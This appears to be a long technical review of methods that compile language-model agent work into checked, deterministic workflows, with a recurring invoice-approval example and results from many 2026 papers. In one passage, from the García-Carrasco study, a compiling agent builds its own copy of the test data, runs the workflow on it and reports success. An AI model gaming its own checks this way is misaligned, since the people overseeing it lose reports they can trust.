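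Overall, 35.56% of the blueprint's plans met every requirement, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS using the same model. The two figures may not be comparable. The paper reports both as averages over three runs on the benchmark's 1,000 test tasks, but three runs of 1,000 tasks can't average 35.56%. That percentage does match 64 out of 180, and the benchmark has 180 validation tasks.

To check whether the blueprint won simply because it had more rules, Qiu and colleagues put the same rules into the rivals' prompts and compared the systems on 100 tasks. ATLAS scored 24.5 and the blueprint 37.2, which suggests that writing a rule in code helps more than stating it in a prompt. But the size of the gap is uncertain, because the blueprint's results on the full benchmark would give it a score of about 71 under the paper's definition.

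Code enforces only the rules written into it. The blueprint broke users' explicit requirements, such as a budget, more often than ATLAS did (336 times versus 265). Qiu and colleagues attribute this to their focus on the rules users leave unstated, and expect that additional checks would close the gap.

Their blueprints also run in production. One diagnoses servers that have run out of memory by copying the memory to a file. Copying pauses the server, which slows the service if the machine is still serving customers. That used to happen about six times a quarter. Now the code blocks the copy until the server has stopped receiving traffic, and the number has fallen to zero. The count is the company's own, but the mechanism is simple enough to make it believable. A similar guard in the invoice workflow could block filing until the manager has agreed.

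Writing a blueprint takes work, though perhaps less than expected. Of 53 workflows that people at Alibaba wrote with a model's help, more than 90% passed their checks within five rounds of dialogue. Some of the others stalled because the business rules contradicted each other, and the people responsible had to resolve the contradiction before anyone could write the code.

### Templates and four validation stages

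In *Compiled AI* (April 2026), Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues go further and remove the model from execution wherever they can. Five of the nine authors work at XY.AI Labs, a company in Palo Alto. The others are at Stanford, Cornell, and Brigham and Women's Hospital, a Harvard Medical School affiliate.

Their system starts from a structured description of the workflow. Software selects a template, which is tested code for a common kind of job, such as processing a batch of documents and resuming after an interruption. The software also adds ready-made modules for tasks like database access and notifications, and puts any legal requirements, such as patient privacy rules, into the prompt. The model then writes only the business logic, usually 20 to 50 lines. For the invoice workflow, the template would receive invoices and retry failed connections, while the model would write the comparison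 with 5,000 and the sequence of approval and filing.

The program then has to pass four stages:

1. **Security:** software searches the code for known dangers, such as exposed passwords or database commands that an outsider could alter.
2. **Syntax:** software parses the code and checks its types and style.
3. **Execution:** the program runs on test inputs in an isolated environment. It must finish, handle errors and return output with the right structure.
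4. **Accuracy:** software compares the program's outputs with known correct answers.

If a stage fails, the model receives the errors and writes the business logic again.

Trooskens and colleagues tested the system on 400 tasks from a public benchmark of function calling, in which a program has to choose the right function and arguments for a natural-language request. It completed 384, or 96%. The other 16 programs parsed and ran without errors but gave wrong answers. Only the accuracy stage caught them, so an office that skipped it would have put those programs into use. To run this stage, the office needs past invoices with the correct outcome recorded for each.

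The compiled programs always gave the same output for the same input. Direct calls to Claude Opus 4.5 did so 95% of the time, even at temperature zero, where small rounding differences on a busy server can still change an answer. The compiled programs were also faster, with a median time of 4.5 milliseconds compared with two seconds for the direct calls.

The paper also reports 100% reliability for deployed programs. This figure comes from a simulated ablation, which calculates what happens with and without the validation stages, not from a record of programs in use. A program that has matched a set of correct answers will match them again, but that is weak evidence about how it will handle other inputs.

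### When compiling pays for itself

Suppose it takes C tokens to generate a program, a direct model call uses a tokens per transaction, and the compiled program uses r. After n transactions, the direct method has used a · n tokens and the compiled one C + r · n. The two are equal when

n = C / (a − r)

In the function-calling test, C was 9,600, a was 552 and r was zero, so n = 9,600 / 552 ≈ 17.4. Compiling therefore uses fewer tokens than direct calls from the 18th transaction onward. After 1,000 transactions, direct calls have used 552,000 tokens, about 57 times as many as the compiled program.

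This calculation leaves out the time people spend describing the workflow, collecting the correct answers and reviewing the program, which may easily cost more than 9,600 tokens. The calculation also assumes that the program needs no model calls. If it still used 500 tokens per transaction, the break-even point would rise from 17 transactions to 185.

### Reading an invoice still takes a model

The second test used 5,680 invoices from many suppliers, and the invoices' text was poorly scanned. The programs had to find key fields, such as the invoice number, date and total, and list the items on each invoice.

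| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Time per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled code with text patterns only | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 ms |
| Compiled code with model calls at fixed points | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 s |
| Direct model calls | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 s |

Without a model, the compiled code did about 60 percentage points worse on key fields. The paper's text gives this gap as 80 points, which doesn't match its table. Text patterns were especially poor at finding amounts of money, getting only 9.2% correct. An office that relied on them would be comparing mostly wrong amounts with its 5,000-euro limit.

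With model calls added, the compiled code matched the direct model's accuracy on key fields, but both still got about one field in five wrong. The compiled code was better at listing items and usually faster, with a median time of 2.7 seconds. However, about a tenth of the invoices needed retries, which raised the mean to 10.3 seconds, and the slowest took three minutes. This version also loses the token savings from the first test, because it calls the model for every new invoice.

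A shorter example in the paper shows how to divide such a task. A health insurer has to decide whether to pay for a GLP-1 drug, one of a group of medicines for diabetes and weight loss. The model reads the patient's notes and fills in four fields: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, their A1C (a measure of blood sugar), their body mass index (BMI), and whether the treatments the insurer requires first have failed. Ordinary code then applies these rules:

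- If the patient has type 2 diabetes, approve.
- Otherwise, if the BMI is at least 30 and the earlier treatments failed, approve.
- Otherwise, deny.

A patient who appeals can find out which rule led to the denial, because the program logs each decision with the version of the rules it used. If a model made the whole decision, it could generate an explanation, but nobody could be sure that the stated reason had determined the outcome.

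The code also checks the model's reading by sending the case to a person if the A1C is not between 3 and 20. The specification requires a different check, that the BMI be between 10 and 100, which the printed code doesn't include. That check may be part of the extraction step, which the paper doesn't print. If it is missing there too, the program checks a number that doesn't affect the decision and fails to check the BMI, which does. The program could then approve a case because the model misread a BMI of 24.0 as 240.

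### Plans made from typed parts

Harikumar (2026), in *PlanCompiler*, doesn't let the model write code at all. Harikumar, an independent researcher, built a library of 25 operations, such as reading a spreadsheet file, filtering rows or storing a table in a database. Each operation has a fixed input type, a fixed output type and a list of required settings. The model writes a plan that names the operations, connects them and fills in the settings. Software then checks that:

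- every operation exists in the library;
- every connection joins two operations in the plan;
- the output type of each operation matches the input type of the next;
- the connections don't form a loop;
- no operation is left unconnected;
- every operation after the first has exactly one input;
- every required setting is present.

If the plan passes, software copies the code for each operation from a file and adds the calls in the right order. The same plan always produces the same program, although the model may write a different plan if someone asks again. The last check tests only whether a setting is present, not what its value is, but it can still prevent mistakes. Harikumar made the sort direction a required setting after finding that plans without it could sort a table in the wrong order without raising an error.

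The test consisted of 300 data-processing tasks. A system passed a task only if it succeeded in three separate runs, without any repair. PlanCompiler, with the small model GPT-4o-mini as its planner, passed 278. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote Python freely, passed 202 and 187 respectively. But Claude passed 45 of the 50 tasks that stored data in a database and read it back, while PlanCompiler passed 42.

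Part of PlanCompiler's lead comes from a naming convention. The tests often required a column called `count`, the name PlanCompiler's counting operation always uses. About 45% of GPT-4.1's failures came from choosing another name, such as `total`. If those failures had been accepted as successes, GPT-4.1 would have passed about 246 tasks. The exact name matters when other software expects it, but a person could also have specified it in the request.

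The type check caught nine of PlanCompiler's 22 failures before anything ran. The other 13 plans passed every check and produced programs that ran, but the output column had the wrong name. In these plans, the model had counted in a database query, the one setting where it could write almost anything, instead of using the counting operation.

As tested, PlanCompiler handles only a linear sequence of operations and can use each operation only once. It couldn't express the invoice workflow, which needs a condition, or any workflow with two approval steps.

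### Turning past runs into programs

If a company's agents already do a task, the traces of their work can serve as the starting point for a program. The program should leave out much of what the traces contain, because agents read documentation, repeat failed calls and look up things they never use.

*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) separates the procedure from these accidents by comparing several traces of the same task and working out which steps depend on which. An agent may do two unrelated things one after the other, so TraceCompiler makes step B wait for step A only if B uses a value that could have come only from A. For example, logging in to a payment app returns an access code that the payment request uses, so the login has to come first. If the value might also have come from the user's request, TraceCompiler marks the link as suspected and doesn't enforce it.

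El Yadouni and Li tested a simplified version of this rule on 3,350 artificial travel-planning dialogues. The simplified rule identified 94% of the true dependencies, and 93% of the dependencies it identified were correct. When they instead assumed that each call depends on the one before it, only 58% of the identified dependencies were correct.

They then compiled a task in which an agent requests money from someone through the payment app Venmo. Three recorded runs had used 34 calls in total, about half of them to read documentation. The compiled workflow needed 11 for the same three cases. It remained unclear where the workflow should look up the recipient, because the agent had found the recipient in the Venmo friends list in two runs and in the phone's contacts in the third, and the traces showed no reason for the difference.

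To test the workflow on new cases, El Yadouni and Li held out each of the three runs in turn and let the workflow use only the ways of finding a recipient that appeared in the other two. The benchmark makes seven checks on the state of the apps after each case. The workflow passed all seven in two cases and one in the third, for a total of 15 out of 21. In the third case, the recipient was only in the phone's contacts, but both of the other runs had used the friends list. The workflow stopped without sending a request, which is better than guessing the recipient of a payment request. These results also depend on code that the researchers wrote by hand to interpret the requests, so they don't measure the compiler alone.

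TraceCompiler refused to compile a second task, which used songs from a to-do list to update a playlist. The traces didn't show whether the agent had added or removed the songs, and a wrong guess could damage someone's playlist. This information was missing partly because the data had been prepared with the commands for viewing, adding and removing songs all under one name. The refusal was justified by the available evidence, though better records might have made it unnecessary.

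### Code, choices and free text

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Alicante published a way to mark which steps of a compiled workflow still need a model. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, have a coding agent read traces and write a workflow with three kinds of step:

- **EXECUTE** runs code, such as comparing an amount with 5,000.
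- **DECIDE** asks a model a question with a limited set of answers, such as which of four departments an invoice belongs to. If the model gives an answer outside the set, the run stops with an error.
- **GENERATE** has a model produce something open-ended, such as a note to a supplier. Software can check only the form of the result, and the text can't determine which step comes next.

A test in simulated apps covered three everyday tasks: following music artists, changing alarms and deleting old songs. On 30 new cases, the compiled workflows succeeded in all 30 and the original agent in 29. The workflows' median cost per run was 98 times lower than the agent's, and a run took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. The song workflow ran without a model, because code could read the year from the request. The artist workflow called a model in one DECIDE step, to identify the musical genre, and the alarm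 workflow used two such steps.

Most of the saving came from removing the agent, which read about 90,000 tokens per run, compared with 452 for the compiled workflow. Using a large model instead of a small specialised one for the DECIDE questions raised the cost per run sevenfold, but it was still a twentieth of the agent's.

Unlike Trooskens and colleagues, they included the cost of collecting the traces in C. For the alarm task, C was $0.063, an agent run cost $0.001573 and a workflow run cost $0.000034, so the break-even point was 0.063 / (0.001573 − 0.000034) ≈ 41 runs. It was 50 runs for the artist task and 31 for the song task.

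One trace was not enough for two of the three tasks. With one trace, the alarm workflow solved four of ten new cases and the song workflow solved two, but both solved all ten with three traces. One trace doesn't show which details can change. For example, a compiler couldn't infer from a record of one 6,200-euro invoice that the manager approved whether the office has a limit, or what happens when the manager refuses.

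The new cases had different users and data, but every request had the same wording as one in the traces. An office whose staff phrase requests in their own ways can't assume the same success rate.

A compiling agent can also take shortcuts. In an early experiment, the agent built its own copy of the artist data from the traces, ran the workflow on that copy and reported that it was correct. The researchers then added a rule that every value must come from the real system. When they compiled each task three times, the nine workflows ranged from 13 to 20 steps, but each solved all its test cases.

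### Recorded clicks

Some office software has no functions that other programs can call, so an automation has to click and type on the screen. Companies have done this for years with hand-written scripts, an approach called robotic process automation (RPA). These scripts are fast, but they often break when the layout changes. *AutoRPA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses a language-model agent to produce such scripts.

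The agent first does the task step by step, recording actions such as "click element 2" or "click at position (144, 278)", which will fail if anything on the screen moves. A second model turns each action into a search for the element's properties. To enter a password, for instance, the script looks for an editable field with the text "password", wherever it is. If several elements match, a model compares them with a short description. A third model then combines the steps into a function, leaves out unnecessary ones and adds loops and conditions.

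AutoRPA tests the function on the example tasks it has already seen. If the function fails, a model examines the screen at that point, and the agent takes over from there or starts again. The model that writes the function then revises it using the record of the failed code and the agent's solution.

One task was to create a note in Markor, an Android text editor. The first example used a file name ending in `.md`, and the function AutoRPA wrote accepted only names with that ending. The second example needed a `.txt` file, so the function stopped at the dialog for naming the file. The agent continued from that screen, entered the name and changed the file type. The revised function could handle both types.

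AutoRPA tries to write a function for each type of task, using three examples and up to three revisions per example. If the function still fails on any example, the agent handles that type of task instead. With GPT-4.1, AutoRPA produced verified functions for 53.4% of the 116 task types in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. These functions succeeded on 88.3% of new tasks.

| Method, with GPT-5 on AndroidWorld | Success | Tokens per task |
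|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 74.1% | 142,500 |
| Compiled functions only | 70.7% | 6,200 |
| Compiled functions, with the agent for the rest | 75.9% | 30,600 |

The combined method led the agent by only two tasks, which is too few to show that it is more accurate, but it used almost four-fifths fewer tokens. Building a function for one type of task took about 233,000 tokens with GPT-4.1. The combined method then saved about 56,000 tokens per task, so it recovered the tokens spent on building after about four tasks. This is much sooner than in the other studies because building a function took only about as many tokens as three or four agent runs, whereas building the alarm workflow took as many as 40 runs.

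With GPT-4.1, the full AutoRPA system succeeded on 51.7% of the tasks. Success fell to 45.5% when the agent no longer helped with repairs, and to 40.2% without the step that turns recorded clicks into searches. When a model wrote the function without a recording of an agent doing the task, success was 32.5%.

### When the interface or the rule changes

Searching for a button by its label still works if the button moves, but may fail if the button is renamed. If the search fails, an error message is the best outcome, because someone can then investigate. The first version of the Markor function stopped with an error if it couldn't find the Save button. The revised version leaves out that check because the button may disappear once the note is saved. It then reports the task as complete, so if an update renamed the button, the function could report success without having saved anything.

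Changes that don't show on the screen can be harder to notice. Suppose the accounting software starts returning amounts in cents instead of euros. A 60-euro invoice would arrive as 6,000, and the compiled workflow would send it to the manager. An agent that reads the documentation before each run might adapt to the change, but a compiled workflow skips that reading, which is partly why it is cheap to run. El Yadouni and Li warn that compiling can turn a change the agent would have handled into a silent error. Their system doesn't check for such changes, and they didn't measure how long a compiled workflow keeps working.

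Frequent changes also raise the cost. If a workflow lasts for m runs before the office has to compile it again, its average cost per run is C/m + r. This is lower than the agent's cost only if m is greater than the break-even number, C / (a − r). For example, the alarm workflow would cost more than the agent if the app changed every 30 runs.

An automation can deal with a change by switching back to an agent. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe PreAct, a system that compares the screen with its program's expected state and returns control to the agent if they don't match. This keeps the work moving, but the least predictable part of the system then handles the most unusual cases. The blueprints at Alibaba instead stop at the failed step, and an engineer can see which assumption no longer holds. Stopping is probably better for invoices, because a day's delay usually does less harm than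 a wrong approval.

A change to a business rule may not cause any error. If the office raises its limit from 5,000 to 8,000 euros, the workflow will keep sending 6,200-euro invoices to the manager until someone edits it. The edit changes only one number, but the collection of correct answers also needs updating, because it still lists the manager's approval as the right outcome for a 6,200-euro invoice. Until then, the accuracy stage will reject the corrected workflow and accept the old one.

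Automatic repair has the same weakness. Qi and colleagues describe a loop in which a model rewrites a function whenever it fails a test, and software adopts the new version only if it passes all the tests. If the tests are outdated, the old function keeps passing them, so the loop never rewrites it. An agent with the limit in its prompt would need only a one-line change to the prompt, although it might still apply the new limit inconsistently.

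A workflow that calls a model to read invoices can behave differently after the provider updates the model, even if the screens and rules stay the same. Trooskens and colleagues recommend monitoring the values the model extracts, since checking their format won't reveal a gradual change in their accuracy. The office could rerun its collection of past invoices after each update and compare the amounts.

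## Which errors pass every check?

A validator can enforce only the rules that someone has written down. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (June 2026) describes a prototype that turned industrial shift logs into summaries for dashboards, compliance records and the next crew. Every summary was valid JSON and seemed plausible to readers, but none met the data contract, which lists the sections that the receiving software needs. A validator that enforced the contract would reject such summaries, but it still couldn't check whether a section describes what happened on the shift.

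The invoice office's validator can also check the manager's intention only as far as someone has turned it into a test or a formula. This is known as the specification problem.

### Valid workflows that do the wrong thing

A model can misread even a clear request. Suppose it takes "over 5,000" to mean "5,000 or more" and writes `if_amount_over(4999, …)`. If amounts are in whole euros, this workflow is wrong only for invoices of exactly 5,000 euros. Misreadings like this help explain why constrained decoding with Synchromesh made many more charts valid than correct, and why 16 programs in the Compiled AI tests ran without errors but gave wrong answers.

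Other requests don't determine which behavior is correct. An invoice for 5,200 dollars is worth about 4,727 euros when a euro costs 1.10 dollars. A workflow that compares 5,200 with 5,000 sends the invoice to the manager, and one that converts the amount to euros first does not. Both workflows fit the manager's sentence, so no check based on it can reject either.

Tests reveal a fault only if one of them uses an input that triggers it. For example, tests with invoices of 4,000 and 6,200 euros don't reveal a wrong limit of 5,500 that keeps an invoice of 5,200 euros from reaching either the manager or the archive. The expected results in a test can also be wrong. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) checked three well-known collections of database questions. They found that mistakes in the collections'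 own answers caused more than two-thirds of the apparent failures by the program that wrote the queries.

The DSL may have no way to express what the office wants. Suppose the manager adds, "If I refuse, tell the accountant." In the invoice language a refusal ends the workflow, so nothing can happen after it. A model that has to write something valid might produce this:

```
request_approval(manager); notify(accountant); file_document()
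```

Every function exists and every type fits, but the accountant now gets a message when the manager agrees and none when the manager refuses.

Even a correct workflow gives a wrong result if it receives a false value. An invoice might show 4,900 euros before tax and 5,831 euros in total. If the approval limit applies to the total but the model that reads the scan puts 4,900 in the amount field, the workflow won't ask for approval. The value passes the schema check because it is a whole number of a reasonable size.

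Detecting false values requires knowing the true ones. *ExtractBench* (2026) compares model output with correct values annotated by people, covering 12,867 fields in 35 PDF documents. Models including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus were unreliable on realistic schemas, and no model produced valid output on a financial schema with 369 fields. Stronger models have come out since the results appeared in February 2026.

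### Finding the part of the system at fault

A developer who finds one of these errors may blame the language model and look for a stronger one. Zhang, Daireaux and Alyaev (2026), in *Before Blaming the LLM, Diagnose the Workflow*, argued in October that this is often the wrong place to start. The researchers, at the Norwegian research centre NORCE, work on a system that turns descriptions of drilling signals into formal statements. The statements use an ontology, which is a fixed vocabulary of a field's concepts and relations. For a request x, an ontology O and a grammar G, the output y has to meet three conditions:

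valid_G(y),  vocab(y) ⊆ O,  adequate_O(y, x)

The output must follow the grammar, use only terms from the ontology, and adequately represent what the request means. Software can check the first two conditions fairly easily, but the third often needs an expert. The researchers divide the possible failures among five parts of the system:

| Part | Typical failure | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The request is ambiguous or leaves something out | Ask the user before generating anything |
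| Generator | The model lacks background knowledge or picks the wrong one of several plausible terms | Supply definitions and examples, and rank the candidates |
| Output language | A term or standard pattern is missing, so the model uses a near match | Extend the vocabulary and keep a library of patterns |
| Validator | The syntax passes but the meaning is wrong | Send doubtful cases to an expert |
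| Repairer | Nobody can locate the fault, so the model just tries again | Record the choices behind each output |

In one case, a user asked for "the semantics for retrieving the Bottom Hole Depth drilling signal". The ontology had about 2,250 classes of object and 200 relations. The system described a signal, a depth and a location at the bottom of the hole, and linked them with two statements. It left out two parts of the reference answer, a separate object for the physical data and a reference frame that defines how to measure the depth. A syntax and type checker could accept the system's answer despite these omissions.

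Zhang and colleagues trace this failure to several causes. The user assumed that "Bottom Hole Depth" implied a reference frame, the system had no stored pattern that included one, and the validator had no rule requiring one. The ontology contained all the necessary terms. A stronger model might have guessed the missing structure, but the researchers recommend writing the pattern down or asking the user. Their position paper draws on experience and earlier literature, so it doesn't measure how common each failure is. They also note that different people might diagnose the same case differently.

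### Accuracy and yield

Some methods look for signs of error without needing the right answer. Alrashed and colleagues, at Google, tested two of them on database queries. One has a model translate the query back into words and compares the result with the original question. For the workflow with `if_amount_over(4999, …)`, the model might write "invoices of 5,000 euros or more", which differs from what the manager wrote. The other method runs the query on small invented datasets, much like unit tests. Together, the methods flagged 64% of the errors made by a leading query generator and missed the rest.

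A system can use such warnings to withhold doubtful outputs and tell the user that it has no reliable answer. This makes the accepted outputs more accurate without correcting any of the others. Two measures show the difference:

accuracy on accepted cases = correct accepted cases / accepted cases

yield = correct accepted cases / all cases

Suppose a model reads 1,000 invoices and gets 800 right. A check flags 128 of the 200 wrong ones (64%), but also flags 80 of the correct ones. The office accepts the remaining 792 invoices, of which 720 are right. Accuracy on accepted invoices rises from 80% to 91%, while yield, the share of all invoices that are both accepted and right, falls from 80% to 72%. Someone has to deal with the 208 withheld invoices, and 72 wrong ones still go through.

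In November 2026, InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reported a benchmark of six reliability layers, which are checks added around a model's output. Two of them, self-correction and voting among several answers to the same question, recovered no accuracy and only withheld doubtful records. Voting can in principle correct an occasional mistake, but it fails when a model repeats the same one, as strong models tend to do.

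Checks in ordinary code did better than paid models in the benchmark, and the quality of the first extraction limited the whole system's yield. InfoQ therefore recommends improving the extraction before adding more checks, and replacing generated values with lookups where possible. For example, the office could take a supplier's account number from its own records instead of having a model read it from each invoice. This is one benchmark from a site for software practitioners, and other data might give different results.

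Withholding invoices can still be worthwhile when a mistake would do more harm than a delay. But an office that measures only its accuracy on accepted invoices could reach 100% by accepting ten easy ones and withholding the rest.

### Asking about the cases that differ

A system can ask the user a question whose answer rules out some of the possible programs, instead of withholding a doubtful workflow. Suppose the office has said only that an invoice of 6,000 euros needs approval and one of 1,000 euros does not. If approval is required above a limit that is a multiple of 1,000 euros, the limit could be 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000 euros.

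The system first asks whether an invoice of 2,500 euros needs approval. If the answer is yes, the limit is 1,000 or 2,000, and a question about 1,500 euros settles which. If the answer is no, the system asks about 3,500 euros. If that invoice needs approval, the limit is 3,000. Otherwise it is 4,000 or 5,000, and a question about 4,500 euros settles which. Three questions are always enough, but two are not, because there are five possible limits and two yes-or-no answers can distinguish only four.

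Asking about 1,500 euros first might leave four possible limits, whereas asking about 2,500 leaves at most three. If the limit can be any of 5,000 whole-euro amounts, 13 well-chosen questions are enough to find it, because each one can halve the remaining possibilities.

These questions can only distinguish between the system's candidate programs. None of them separates "over 5,000" from "5,000 or more". To do that, the system would need a candidate for each reading and a question about an invoice of exactly 5,000 euros.

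### Questions based on a model's drafts

In a general programming language, nobody can list every program that fits the examples. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, therefore have a language model supply the candidates. Their method, published in November, works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 programs that are meant to fit the examples so far, and software discards those that don't.
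2. Software runs the rest on 64 sample inputs and groups the programs that give the same outputs on all of them. Each group's weight depends on how likely the model considers its programs.
3. The system asks for the correct output on the input whose answer should reduce the uncertainty between groups the most.
4. It discards every program that gives a different output. If too few remain, the model writes new ones.
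5. When one group has more than half of the total weight, the system returns a program from it. Otherwise it asks another question.

If the right group starts with a weight p of at most one half, and every answer is guaranteed to provide at least γ bits of information, the number of questions is at most

⌊ (1/γ) · log₂(1 / 2p) ⌋ + 1

The brackets mean rounding down. In the example with five equally likely limits, p is 1/5. The least informative answer reduces three possibilities to two, which provides log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits. The formula then gives three questions, as before. The formula limits how many questions the system asks, but it doesn't guarantee that the program is right.

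Chan and Cotterell tested the method on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions. The system is given one example of what a function does, can request more, up to 30 in total, and then has to reproduce the function. The table compares the method with an agent that uses the same model but chooses its own questions.

| Model | Accuracy, agent | Accuracy, new method | Examples seen, agent | Examples seen, new method |
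|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.0% | 33.4% | 11.1 | 10.8 |
| Olmo3-7B | 6.4% | 24.0% | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8% | 22.9% | 19.5 | 9.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 23.9% | 17.0% | 16.2 | 13.5 |

The new method was more accurate for five of the six models tested, all but Ministral-8B. Asking questions improved accuracy. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote 112 programs and software returned one from the largest group without asking any questions, accuracy was only 22.4%. The rule for choosing questions had little effect on accuracy, but the best rule needed about one fewer example per function than choosing questions at random.

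Depending on the model, between 34% and 63% of runs settled on a wrong program, mainly because of overconfidence: the largest group was right far less often than its weight suggested. In the invoice case, if 40 of 64 fitting drafts had a limit of 5,000 euros, that group could start with more than half the weight, and the system would return it without asking any questions. In another 13% to 49% of runs, none of the model's programs fitted the answers. All six models are small and well behind the best of late 2026, which would probably write better programs.

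Errors can also pass when the sample inputs don't expose them. If none of the 64 invoices is for exactly 5,000 euros, "over 5,000" and "5,000 or more" end up in the same group, and the difference can't trigger a question. When Chan and Cotterell used more sample inputs, runs settled on the right group less often, but a program from that group was more likely to be truly correct.

### When the program contains a neural network

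Questions become harder to use when the finished program calls a neural network, as the invoice workflow does if a model reads the scans. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a handwritten ledger. A user wants to count the entries over 5 dollars. The four entries are a 3, a digit that could be 0 or 8, a digit that could be 6 or 9, and a 7. The user reads the second digit as a 0 and answers 2. If the network reads it as an 8, the correct program returns 3 instead of 2, so an ordinary synthesizer discards that program.

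Their tool, SmartLabel, uses conformal prediction, which replaces each reading with a set of possible readings that very probably includes the right one. The correct program can now return either 2 or 3, so SmartLabel keeps it. Many wrong programs also remain. To eliminate them, SmartLabel can ask for the correct output on another input, or for the right label of something the network may have misread, such as the second digit.

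SmartLabel chooses the question whose least helpful answer would eliminate the largest share of programs. If P is the set of remaining programs and Pₐ the set that would remain after answer a, that share is

( |P| − maxₐ |Pₐ| ) / |P|

For the five possible invoice limits, a question about 2,500 euros scores (5 − 3) / 5 = 40%, and one about 1,500 euros scores 20%.

The researchers tested SmartLabel on 112 tasks involving image editing, image search and arithmetic with photographed digits. Each task began with an average of about 1,500 candidate programs. SmartLabel found the right one in 98% of runs, while two earlier methods that treated the network's readings as correct found it in 65% and 58%. SmartLabel needed 4.9 questions on average, compared with 94 when it chose questions at random. Choosing questions by expected benefit, based on the network's confidence, took 7.9, partly because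 the network sometimes gave wrong readings high confidence.

Barnaby and colleagues designed SmartLabel for a fixed set of inputs, such as an album of photographs. But an office keeps receiving new invoices, and a clerk's answers about last month's scans can't prevent the network from misreading next month's.

### When the user answers wrongly

Both studies simulated the user who answers the questions. Chan and Cotterell took the answers from the hidden function, and Barnaby and colleagues took them from the known correct programs and labels. The results therefore show how the methods work with a user who never makes a mistake.

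Under Chan and Cotterell's rule, a program keeps its weight only if it agrees with every answer. A single wrong answer therefore reduces the right program's weight to zero, and later answers can't restore it. SmartLabel's guarantee also assumes that every answer is accurate.

Suppose the office's limit is 5,000 euros, but the manager mistakenly says that an invoice of 2,500 euros needs approval. This leaves 1,000 and 2,000 euros as the possible limits. The manager then correctly says that 1,500 euros needs no approval, and the system returns a limit of 2,000 euros. The system can't detect the mistake because this limit fits everything the manager said.

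Barnaby and colleagues describe older synthesizers that tolerate wrong examples by looking for the program that disagrees with the examples least. That approach needs more than the minimum number of answers, because in the shortest series of questions about the five limits, every possible set of answers fits one limit perfectly. An extra question about 4,000 euros would expose the mistake, because the manager would say that 4,000 euros needs no approval, although 2,500 euros supposedly does. The system could then repeat its earlier questions. Chan and Cotterell suggest that their framework could be extended to users who make mistakes, but they haven't tested this.

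### "Eliminated by design"

Some companies promise more than these results support. Kognitos, which sells office automation, says in its March 2026 article *What is Neurosymbolic AI?* that the risk of hallucination is "eliminated by design" because a symbolic layer checks every output against business rules before the system acts. But on a separate definition page, also titled *What is neurosymbolic AI?*, the company answers "No" to the question of whether the technology eliminates every kind of error. It warns there that an extracted invoice amount can be wrong even when the calculation that uses it follows the rules.

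The two statements are compatible only if "hallucination" means an output that breaks a written rule. One rule in the March article requires an invoice to match its purchase order within 2%. This rule would stop a payment of $200,000 on an order for $20,000. But if a model reads an invoice for 5,050 euros as 4,990, the amount is 1.2% below the order, so it passes the check, and the workflow doesn't send it to the manager.

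## Does the symbolic part still help when the model is strong?

Many of the models in these experiments are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A better model writes fewer invalid programs and misreads fewer requests, so a grammar, a search or a repair tool has less to correct.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that building researchers' understanding of a task into a program helps at first, but general methods that improve as computers get faster eventually do better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. By that reasoning, hand-written rules for office workflows give only a temporary advantage.

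The opposing view is that some benefits of symbolic structure don't depend on the model's skill. A stronger model is more likely to write a correct workflow, but its answer still isn't a proof. Calling the model for every invoice also costs more than comparing the invoice amount with 5,000, and an auditor can read that comparison but not the billions of weights in a neural network.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Sutton named both search and learning as methods that keep improving with more computation. And a checker that tests finished programs contains no instructions for writing them. Sutton's argument applies most directly to parts that supply know-how, such as templates and hand-written repair rules.

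### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

In 2023 symbolic tools were far ahead on some tasks. *Efficient Bottom-Up Synthesis for Programs with Local Variables* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents Arborist, which learns web automations from a person's recorded actions. One task was to look up a list of email addresses on a website that reports data leaks. Each results page contains both the message for a leaked address and the message for a safe one, and a hidden setting determines which appears. So a script that repeated the recorded path to the message could report every address as safe. Arborist considers thousands of ways to identify each element on a page. It found the intended program for 123 of 131 tasks, usually in less than a second.

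GPT-3.5 failed even on some of the simplest tasks. It could call a task unsolvable in one run and write a program for it in the next. Li and colleagues describe this case study as mainly a sanity check and accept that better prompts might have helped.

By March 2026 the contest was much closer. Egolf and colleagues compared language models with a leading symbolic tool on four kinds of task, all with formal specifications:

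- **Controllers:** build a circuit like Church's arbiter from a formula about what must always or eventually happen.
- **Functions:** write a function that follows a given grammar and meets a logical condition.
- **Protocols:** fill in missing parts of the rules by which several computers coordinate.
- **Recursive functions:** complete functions that work on lists, trees and similar data.

GPT-5 had one attempt per task. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, could try repeatedly until a verifier accepted its answer or it reached the time limit, which was 10 minutes, or 15 for recursive functions. The table shows the number of tasks solved and the average time per solved task.

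| Tasks | Symbolic tool | GPT-5, one try | Qwen, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 433 controllers | 396 (4.6 s) | 229 (107 s) | 50 (165 s) |
| 148 functions | 137 (1.8 s) | 143 (29 s) | 96 (28 s) |
| 171 protocols | 140 (71 s) | 136 (102 s) | 102 (35 s) |
| 42 recursive functions | 41 (39 s) | 41 (48 s) | 39 (9 s) |

GPT-5 was far behind on controllers and about level elsewhere. Qwen's low average time on protocols excludes the tasks it failed, each of which used the full ten minutes. With those included, Qwen ran for about 12.5 hours to solve 102 tasks, while the symbolic tool ran for about 8 hours to solve 140.

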